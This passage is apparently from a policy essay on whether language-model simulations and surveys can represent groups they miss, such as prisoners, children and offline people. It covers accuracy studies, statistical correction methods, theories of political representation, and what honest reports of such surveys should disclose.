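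People changed about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks, so 72.8% is a good result. The model with only demographic information was barely better than assuming that everyone holds the most common view. In research on patients, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule based on what most Americans want. It predicted that patients would want treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and the patients' own stand-ins were right in 78.4%. In both fields, a stand-in with limited information did about as well as the majority view, but finding out the majority view of a missing group requires surveying that group.

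Longer profiles also restored some of the missing variety. The spread of simulated answers was 70% of the real spread with demographic information and 87% with interviews and survey answers. Simulated people were still too consistent. The average correlation between political ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulation and 0.38 in the richest one. Software such as Polis would therefore tend to find sharper opinion groups among simulated people than among real ones.

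The two studies' results may differ because Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 and tested the twins on new material, while Park and colleagues used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and a well-known survey. Interviews did not improve predictions of how participants would behave in games with real money, so a detailed profile may help more with familiar attitudes than with unfamiliar situations. Questions about a chatbot's replies could involve either.

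For missing people, the larger problem is obtaining these profiles. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A developer who can interview a prisoner for two hours could use ten minutes to ask about chatbots directly. Building a simulation makes sense only if the developer expects to have many more questions later and has the prisoner's permission to use the interview this way.

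### Poor, offline and non-English-speaking groups

Bang and colleagues measured accuracy in a unit that makes sense to a survey team. A model is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the answers of r people chosen at random:

r = average variance of one person's answer / average squared error of the model

They tested 16 models on 961 older survey questions and found that the models were as accurate as random samples of between 6 and 23 respondents. The table shows the results for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The last column gives the typical error of a random sample of the equivalent size on a question that splits people 60 to 40.

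| Survey | Worth in respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 345 | 3 points |
| New US polls, conducted after the model's training | 54 | 7 points |
| European Social Survey | 45 | 7 points |
| Afrobarometer | 17 | 12 points |
| Latinobarómetro (Latin America) | 17 | 12 points |
| GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions asked in many countries | 13 | 14 points |

The first figure is probably inflated, because the model may have memorised published results. The figure of 17 is rare evidence of how well a model predicts the views of populations that web surveys largely miss, since Afrobarometer's results include many offline people. However, it does not separate offline people from online people in the same populations.

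Some errors are much larger than these averages. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's total squared error, and the output doesn't show which questions those are.

Bang and colleagues also tested 12 models on a task very similar to AI value elicitation, predicting how people would judge four candidate replies to each of 130 prompts. The models' predictions were equivalent to judgments from 5 to 14 human annotators. OpenAI's 2025 exercise, which used the same kind of comparison, had about 1,000 participants.

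Within countries, the evidence on whether language models can answer for disadvantaged groups is mixed but mostly unfavourable. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center found that digital twins made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues compared more than 70,000 simulated answers with US data from the World Values Survey in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026). Adding personal traits to the prompt did not clearly improve the simulated answers overall, and it disproportionately distorted those for underrepresented groups.

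*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that accuracy was broadly similar across genders, age groups and types of household. Park and colleagues found that detailed profiles narrowed some gaps in accuracy between groups. With demographic information alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best and worst predicted education groups. With interviews and survey answers, that gap fell to 2.7 points, which is no more than the difference in how consistently these groups answered when asked twice. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

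A simulation can make members of a group too similar to each other and make groups too different. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), another part of the Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Suppose 60% of offline people accept a rule, but a model that relies on stereotypes estimates 20%. If the simulated offline people formed their own cluster under group-aware consensus, they could block a rule that most real offline people would accept.

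There is less evidence from outside the English-speaking world. Park and colleagues worked only in English. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reports accuracy above 90% on questions about trust in Chile, but accuracy varied widely between questions and was highest for people aged 45 to 59. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a systematic review of language models in survey research, found few studies that tested the models across several populations or languages.

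Training a model on survey data can help where such data exist. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model fitted to European surveys. On held-out questions from surveys it had trained on, its error was 19% smaller than the error from using the national figure. But it did worse than the alternatives in the comparison on entirely new questions, and most of a developer's questions about chatbots would be new.

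### Why simulations of missing groups are hard to check

To find out whether a simulation of a group is accurate, researchers have to compare it with real answers from that group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) collects examples of how researchers have checked simulations against human data. For missing groups, the developer doesn't have that data.

Good results for one group are weak evidence about another. Claude Fable 5.2's typical error was about 3 points on the General Social Survey but four times as large on African surveys. The problem is probably even worse for languages with few speakers and people who rarely write online. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that training data are unlikely to represent people who have never used the internet or cultures that rely on speech more than writing.

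Asking several models and looking for agreement does not help much either. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the two best models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the truth. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all 16 models produced an estimate as accurate as a survey of 25 respondents, barely better than the best model alone, which matched a survey of 23. The models probably learned from much the same text, so they have the same gaps.

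Human judgement is not a reliable check on digital twins. Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how the twins would behave, and the experts mostly failed.

Developers could make better use of existing surveys by testing whether a model can predict their results. With The Marshall Project's prison surveys, for example, they could check whether the model predicts that most Republicans in prison supported a higher minimum wage. Responses submitted on paper to the British government's survey could provide a similar test for people who avoid the internet. A model that failed such a test would be a poor choice for simulating these groups. Passing would be less conclusive, because the model might have been trained on the published results, and a model that predicts prisoners' views on wages may not predict their views on chatbots.

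### Testing questions before a survey

Many defenders of simulation don't propose to replace respondents. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) uses simulated answers to find unclear wording and plan the analysis, but keeps them out of the final data. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also accept that simulation may be reasonable in pilot studies, or where taking part would expose people to distressing material.

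*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested this use on 22 questions. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 with the actual ranking. But it again produced too little disagreement, and it got some group differences wrong. For example, it predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than white respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

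A developer could use a model this way to discard questions on which nearly everyone would probably agree. The developer would still need real members of the group to find misunderstandings, such as children mistaking an opinion question for a quiz.

### Combining simulated and real answers

Simulated answers can also make a small survey more precise. Bang and colleagues cite a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, in which researchers use real answers to correct a model's predictions. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

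corrected estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people interviewed

Suppose a prison's records give the age, sentence and education of all 1,000 inmates. A model simulates an answer for each of them, and 60% of the simulated answers support a rule. The developer then interviews 100 inmates at random and finds 45% support, compared with 58% in the simulated answers for the same 100 people. The model has overestimated support by 13 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 13 = 47%.

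Correcting the model's answers with interviews removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is, if the interviewed inmates are a random sample and answer honestly. If inmates who distrust technology refuse to take part, the correction has the same nonresponse error as an ordinary survey.

How much precision the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. If there are far more simulated answers than real ones and researchers give them the best possible weight, the number of interviews effectively grows by this factor:

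gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers within the group. At the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, 100 interviews become worth 104. At 0.6, they would be worth 156, but a model would probably need a lot of information about every inmate to reach that level.

Bang and colleagues use a different method that needs only a model's prediction for the whole group. They treat the prediction as a number of extra respondents:

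pooled estimate = (n × survey result + w × model's prediction) / (n + w)

Here n is the number of real respondents and w is the weight given to the model. The best choice of w is r, the number of respondents the model is worth. For example, 40% of 50 randomly chosen prisoners might support a rule, while a model worth 10 respondents predicts 60%. The pooled estimate is then (50 × 40 + 10 × 60) / 60 = 43%. On average, such an estimate is as accurate as one from 60 interviews.

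Unlike the correction above, pooling leaves some of the model's bias in the result, so the developer needs to know r for the group being surveyed. Suppose the developer assumes that the model is worth 20 respondents, as it is in ordinary national surveys, but for prisoners it is worth only 2. Pooling it with 20 real interviews would then be about as accurate as seven interviews, which is worse than using the 20 interviews alone. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, pooling was always more accurate than using real respondents alone, even when they estimated r from other surveys. But those tests covered established surveys and recent polls of whole countries, not groups that surveys usually miss.

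The most impressive results come from combining a model with a survey of the general public. A model often makes similar errors for a group and for the whole population, and subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the shared part:

estimate for the group = real result for the public + (prediction for the group − prediction for the public)

If a language model predicts that 70% of the public and 60% of people over 65 support a rule, and a survey finds that 58% of the public supports it, subtracting the predicted 10-point gap gives an estimate of 48% for people over 65. Bang and colleagues tested this method on 20 groups in a US poll, defined by traits such as age and party. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions alone were as accurate as surveying 27 members of a group. The subtraction raised this equivalent sample size to 116, and putting the public's result directly into the prompt raised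 it to 163. Adding 25 real members of each group raised it to 186, while the best method without a language model reached 46 with the same 25 people.

A developer could use this subtraction to report the views of ordinary demographic groups more precisely, but it is riskier for missing groups. If the model's errors for the group and the public are equally large, the subtraction helps only when the correlation between those errors is above 0.5. In the poll, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.89, but nobody can calculate it for a group that hasn't given real answers. If the model's estimate that 60% of prisoners support the rule were correct and only its estimate for the public were wrong, the subtraction would make the figure for prisoners 12 points too low.

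Bang and colleagues recommend keeping full human samples for populations that are underrepresented online and for individual questions on which a lot depends. When money is short, they advise asking a few people every question rather than asking many people half of the questions and simulating the rest. With an average of 50 interviews per question, the first plan was equivalent to 81 respondents and the second to 72. A developer with 20 possible rules and a small budget for interviewing prisoners should therefore ask each prisoner about all 20 if time allows, and otherwise about a random selection, so that every rule gets some real answers.

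## When is a missing group legitimately represented?

An accurate estimate of what a missing group's members would probably say does not show that anyone was entitled to speak for them, or that they could object if the estimate was wrong. Similarly, few people would agree to cancel an election even if a poll could predict the result perfectly.

A developer that claims to represent a missing group could mean any of the following:

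| Claim | What would support it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the result matches what the group would say | Answers from a good sample of the group | Online pensioners stood in for offline ones, who think differently |
| Authority: someone entitled to speak for the group has done so | An election, an appointment or a legal duty | A charity director spoke for prisoners who had never heard of her |
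| Voice: members of the group can object and get a hearing | A complaints procedure they can use, and a duty to answer them | The only complaints form is on a website that prisoners cannot open |

Having the authority to speak for a group is different from describing its views accurately. Prisoners might elect a spokesman who misjudges what most of them want, but he would still have the authority to speak for them. A language model might predict their answers perfectly without having that authority.

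### Acting for people and describing them

Most discussions of political representation start from a 1967 book by the theorist Hanna Pitkin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished four views. The formal view concerns how representatives get their position and whether people can punish or remove them. On the descriptive view, representatives should resemble the people they represent. On the symbolic view, people must accept them as standing for the group, and on the substantive view, they must serve the group's interests.

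A survey sample that matches the census is representative only in the descriptive sense. *The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) quotes Pitkin's definition of representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A developer would not meet this definition if it measured prisoners' opinions perfectly and then ignored them, or if it looked after prisoners' interests but took no notice of what they said.

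Wishes and interests can also conflict. Theorists call a representative who follows people's wishes a delegate, and a representative who relies on his or her own judgement a trustee. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that Pitkin wanted to keep part of each role, and to judge representatives who go against people's wishes by the reasons they give. If teenagers want a chatbot that acts like a friend with feelings, a developer that refuses to provide it could still be acting for them, but it would owe them an explanation.

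Some representatives have no formal tie to the people they speak for. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge uses the term surrogate representation for a legislator who speaks for people in someone else's district. According to Lavi's *Surrogate representation in a comparative perspective*, Mansbridge meant this to compensate people whose candidate lost or who hold minority views where they live. Surrogates can also speak for missing groups in value elicitation. For example, the three statements about disability in Collective Constitutional AI may have come from disabled people, or from others who had them in mind. Surrogates can get a missing group's concerns put to a vote, but the group can't dismiss a surrogate who gets them wrong.

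It may help if the surrogate belongs to the group. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge answers "a contingent yes" and argues that disadvantaged groups gain from being represented by their own members in at least four contexts. A former prisoner, for example, may hear things from inmates that they would not tell a lawyer. But Pitkin saw a tension between resemblance and accountability. Inmates have no way to replace the former prisoner just because he shares their experience.

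Saward criticises Pitkin for taking the represented group as given. Anyone who speaks for a group also has to depict it, and the depiction is always selective. Saward therefore analyses representation as a claim with five parts, which fit the Collective Intelligence Project's description of its Global Dialogues as the world's "most representative signal" of what people want from AI:

| Part of the claim | In this example |
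|---|---|
| Maker | The Collective Intelligence Project |
| Subject, which stands for something | The dialogues |
| Object, the group as the maker depicts it | A world public with certain wishes about AI |
| Referent, the group itself | The world's people |
| Audience | AI developers and other readers |

According to Saward, people can always dispute a claim to represent them by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they have to hear the claim first, and offline people may never hear one made on a website. Saward also warns that a claim can silence the people it describes. If a developer announces that it knows what prisoners want, others may see no need to ask the prisoners.

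*Making Representations*, a later summary of Saward's view, argues that a claim to represent a group gains some democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Silence from people who never heard the claim is not acceptance. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* makes a related distinction between acting for people and portraying them as something. A simulation that predicts 60% of offline people would oppose a rule portrays them as opponents of it but does not act for them.

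### Decisions that come before any survey

Some researchers want AI systems to follow the combined values of society, an approach called social choice ethics. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that society has no single set of combined values, because the result of combining them depends on three decisions that designers have to make first.

**Standing** is the question of whose views count. Baum considers the standing of children, violent criminals, future generations, animals and AI systems themselves. Leaving out children would exclude many people, since about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. It could also shift the result, for example because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people.

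**Measurement** is how designers find out what those people value. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how cars should drive would save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing it at all. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates.

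**Aggregation** is how designers combine the views. As the voting rules compared earlier show, the same answers can produce different winners.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the public, because they would first have to decide which public to ask. Baum gives the example of women's right to vote in the United States, which men voted to introduce. Similarly, a survey on whether prisoners should take part in surveys needs a rule about whether prisoners may answer it.

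Baum concludes that the moral case for social choice ethics is weak, since designers cannot use it to avoid imposing their own values. This is a strong objection to any developer that claims to be merely following the public. It is a weaker objection to consulting the public, because Baum accepts that designers who write the values themselves face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations. A developer can't avoid choosing whom to include, but it can explain its choice and test whether a different one would have changed the result.

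The choice is also open to abuse. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or group people in a way that favours one side. Huang and colleagues had a technical reason for admitting only people familiar with generative AI. But a company that wanted approval for its existing rules could use the same filter to find friendlier respondents, and outsiders could not tell from the results alone which motive was behind it.

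### Should everyone affected have a say?

The most inclusive position is the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many people credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who saw it behind slogans such as "no taxation without representation". The main argument for it is that people need a way to defend themselves against decisions that could harm them, because others may not notice or care.

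Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that who is affected by a decision can depend on the decision itself. Prisoners are affected if a government decides that AI should monitor their phone calls, but not if it leaves things as they are. Organisers can't wait for the result before choosing whom to ask, so Goodin favours including everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. But somebody also has to choose which questions to put to the vote, and almost anyone could have a stake in that choice. Fully applied, the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since this is impossible, Goodin suggests that international law could let people claim compensation for what others decide.

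Nobody could hold a world election on every rule for chatbots, but a survey could give everyone a small chance of being asked by drawing a random sample of a few thousand people. Such a sample is possible in principle, though cost and limited access to some groups make it hard to draw.

It is also hard to decide how much influence each person should get. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that if the right to take part rests on people's interests, it is not obvious that everyone's right should be equal. Prisoners, for example, have far more at stake in the monitoring of their calls than other people. A developer could give their answers extra weight on that question, or at least report them separately so that the majority's view does not hide theirs.

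Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. If a decision harms people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, even if the remedy turns out not to be a vote. A developer could apply this test to each proposed rule by listing who might be worse off and checking whether any of them took part.

### Does a developer answer only to its users?

A company might reply that it is not a government. Its users chose the product, agreed to its terms and know how it behaves, and they can leave if they dislike its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such pressure from customers and investors as market accountability. On this view, Anthropic was right to interview only Claude users.

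This position is reasonable for matters such as how often a chatbot makes jokes, which hardly concern anyone else. It fails when the person affected isn't the customer. A prison that buys software to monitor calls can cancel the contract, but the prisoners can't. Goodin makes a similar point about fishing quotas, which may bind only a country's own fishermen but also affect foreign ones.

Some theorists would give a vote only to people who are subject to a law. Users who have accepted a company's terms are in roughly that position. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct this view sympathetically but conclude that the all-affected principle must supplement it.

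### Is a fair procedure enough?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that aligning AI with human values does not require finding the one true moral theory. As Huang and colleagues summarise him, it requires principles that people widely consider fair, and a process can produce such principles if it gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People may then accept the result even if they disagree with some of the principles. A defender of this view could add that no process reaches everyone, and that elections are valid even when many people don't vote.

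Huang and colleagues present their method as one possible approach to a fair process, because all participants were equally able to express their views and vote. But equal treatment of participants does not make the entry rules fair. People who had not read about generative AI had no vote, even though the resulting model may affect them too.

Coverage error, where people never had a chance to take part, is usually a more serious problem for legitimacy than nonresponse, where people were invited but didn't take part, even though both can cause the same statistical bias. A person who declined an invitation gave up an opportunity, unless fear or an inflexible job forced her to, so she has weaker grounds for complaint than someone who never had one.

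In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes how organisers in Taiwan sent 200,000 random text messages asking what to do about AI-generated scam advertisements. The 447 people who took part mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation. They discussed the problem in groups of ten, and within months new laws had unanimous support in parliament. People who ignored the message have little ground to complain that they were excluded, but people without a phone do, because they could not have received the invitation.

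### Rights that no survey can override

Infants, people with severe dementia and future generations cannot answer a survey, however fair it is. Baum considers future generations especially vulnerable because people tend to value them less than those alive today. Rights can protect missing groups without anyone having to guess their opinions. For example, a developer could refuse to let its models eavesdrop on prisoners' conversations with their lawyers, whatever a survey found.

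The best argument for this approach is that a majority should not be able to vote away other people's safety, and missing groups are the easiest to outvote. The approach also avoids much of the problem of deciding who belongs to the electorate, because outsiders have less need of a vote in a group's decisions if the group may not seriously harm them.

But rights leave most questions about chatbots open. No basic right determines how a chatbot should discuss religion or how readily it should offer medical advice. People also have to interpret rights. A teenager's right to privacy might require a chatbot to keep her worries from her parents, or it might require the company not to store them. If only adults choose between these interpretations, children are again left out. Rights are best treated as a minimum. They protect people who were not asked, but they don't remove the need to ask those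 who can answer.

### Consultation without power

Some critics think consulting people is worth little if the AI company keeps all the power. Tang argues that a small group of researchers and executives controls AI systems, while "those most affected have almost no voice", and calls for the public to have real, ongoing power to steer them. The company usually chooses the questions, interprets the answers and decides what to do. It can then cite the consultation as evidence of public support, which makes its rules harder to criticise than if it had asked nobody. Huang and colleagues mention a distinction between inclusion and participation. People whose writing is in a model's training data are included in the model but have no say in how it behaves.

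OpenAI's 2025 exercise is a good test case because the company published its own account of the exercise's limits. OpenAI says greater legitimacy is a key goal, but warns that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people can find those parts harder to interpret. This warning is about automation, not who was missing. Exclusion is surely the bigger legitimacy problem for someone kept out by the English-reading requirement.

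The participants had influence but no power to decide. OpenAI notes that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Its internal reviewers also weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints. Some of these limits are easy to defend, because participants judged individual replies and had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. The consultation was not a pretence, since OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes.

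Giving participants binding power would not necessarily be better for missing groups. If the sample leaves out prisoners, a binding vote lets everyone else decide for them, and nobody can correct the result. The right to a reply might be more useful to a missing group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mansbridge's distinction between accountability as being open to punishment and accountability as giving an account of one's actions. A developer could promise in advance to explain its actions to every under-represented group and let the group respond.

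### Prisoners and the right to vote

Many countries bar at least some prisoners from voting. Defenders of such bans argue that people who commit serious crimes should lose their say in making the law, and that losing the vote teaches respect for civic duties. Opponents reply that prison is meant to take away liberty, not citizenship, and that the state controls prisoners' lives more closely than anyone else's. Such bans also allow a government to take the vote from its critics by imprisoning them.

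In *Hirst v United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners breached the right to free elections, because it applied automatically, whatever the prisoner's offence, sentence length or circumstances. The court accepted that states have wide discretion to restrict prisoners' voting rights. Britain later made small changes but kept the ban for most convicted prisoners at general elections.

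The case for banning prisoners from voting does not justify excluding them from surveys. A prisoner who can't vote may still write to a newspaper or a member of parliament, and answering questions about AI is closer to that than to electing a government. The ban is also no reason to exclude people awaiting trial, since no court has convicted them.

A developer might still worry about how prisoners would answer. Baum notes that one could argue for excluding dangerous people as unfit, since they might, for example, teach self-driving cars to drive recklessly. But he warns that ideas about who is unfit have changed dramatically over time. A conviction is also a crude test of unfitness, because both tax evaders and murderers can have one. If some prisoners want chatbots to help with fraud, a developer can forbid that with a fixed rule and still survey prisoners.

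Including prisoners in a survey makes the result more accurate but gives nobody authority to speak for them. An elected prisoners' council could speak with some authority, but only for prisoners in its own prison. To have a voice as well, prisoners need a way to complain without going through staff, such as confidential letters to an outside body.

### Who can speak for children?

Some reformers have proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. Baum suggests that excluding children may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. This argument is plausible for questions such as how much to spend on schools, but not where the interests of parents and children conflict.

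Suppose a population of 100 has 30 parents, 25 children and 45 other adults. They consider a rule that a chatbot should tell parents what their children ask it. Support for the rule is 80% among the parents, 40% among the other adults and 20% among the children.

| Who votes | Votes in favour | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 42 of 75 | 56% |
| Adults, with parents casting their children's votes as they cast their own | 62 of 100 | 62% |
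| Adults and children | 47 of 100 | 47% |

In this case, the parents' extra votes move the result further from what it would be if the children voted themselves, so the children would be better off with no votes than with votes cast by their parents.

Parents have legal authority to decide many things for their own child, and a guardian may have similar authority for a refugee child who arrives alone. This authority doesn't entitle them to speak for children in general. A children's commissioner, an office several countries have created to promote children's rights and interests, has a better claim to do that. A commissioner usually has no child of their own in the dispute and can demand answers from companies more forcefully than a child can. But commissioners get their authority from the law, not from children, who can't vote them out.

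Accuracy, authority and voice may therefore have to come from different sources. A survey can show what children want, and a commissioner can argue for their interests when those differ from what they want. Children also need a way to object without going through their parents, such as a button in the chatbot that sends a complaint to the commissioner. This would also support their right to be heard under Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

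### Offline people and systems they never use

An AI system may assess a British pensioner's claim for a welfare benefit even if she has never been online. She is not the system's user, so a developer that answers only to users would not ask for her views. Although a chatbot survey would leave her out, she can vote for the politicians who oversee the benefits office. They have authority to act for her and can require the office to let a human review her case.

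Her weak point is voice, because most people in Britain have not heard of these systems, and nobody can object to a decision they don't know a machine helped to make. A letter telling her that a machine was involved, with a telephone number for appeals, would help her more than adding another hundred respondents to a web survey.

A farmer in Malawi whose bank uses an American AI model to assess loans can vote for politicians who regulate the bank, but not for those who regulate the developer. Fung and Gray recount that a friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because they affected his country. In a 2024 chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that living near each other used to be a good sign that people affected each other's lives, but no longer is. Few governments will let foreigners vote on the ground that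 they are affected. A developer can survey them without changing who can vote, so their absence from most surveys is harder to excuse.

### What an honest report should disclose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts "something that is left out" among the components of political representation on almost any account, so researchers who name the people their survey missed are not admitting to an unusual failure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's code already requires members to disclose who paid for a survey, how the questions were worded, what population was studied, and how they recruited and weighted the sample.

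Value elicitation needs a few more items, because developers use the answers to write rules for people who did not take part. The table contrasts vague and honest wording for a hypothetical web survey.

| Subject | Vague wording | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views count | "We asked the public." | "We asked US adults on an online panel. Our policy team chose this population." |
| No chance of selection | "Our sample was diverse." | "People who are offline, in prison or under 18 could not take part." |
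| Nonresponse | "1,000 people responded." | "We invited 12,000 people and 1,000 finished. We do not know how the others differ." |
| Possible effect | "60% support the rule." | "60% of respondents support it. If 7% of adults are offline, their answers could put the total anywhere from 56% to 63%, before other errors." |
| Stand-ins | "We included prisoners' perspectives." | "A language model simulated prisoners' answers. We have not compared these with real ones." |
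| Authority | "We consulted community representatives." | "We asked two charities. The people they help did not elect them." |
| Power | "The public shaped our rules." | "Participants made 40 proposals. Our staff adopted 12 and rejected 28, for the reasons below." |
| Objections | "We welcome feedback." | "Anyone may object online, by post or by telephone. We publish our replies." |

Developers should also publish enough for others to check their choices. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised data and the code they used to build the constitution, and listed the subjective decisions they had made, so anyone can recalculate the results with a different cut-off or number of opinion groups. For small groups such as prisoners, developers may have to publish only totals to protect privacy.

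The most useful disclosure may be one that a developer writes before the survey begins, stating which groups it expects to miss and what result would make it go and ask them. That way, the developer can't decide afterwards that those groups' absence did not matter.
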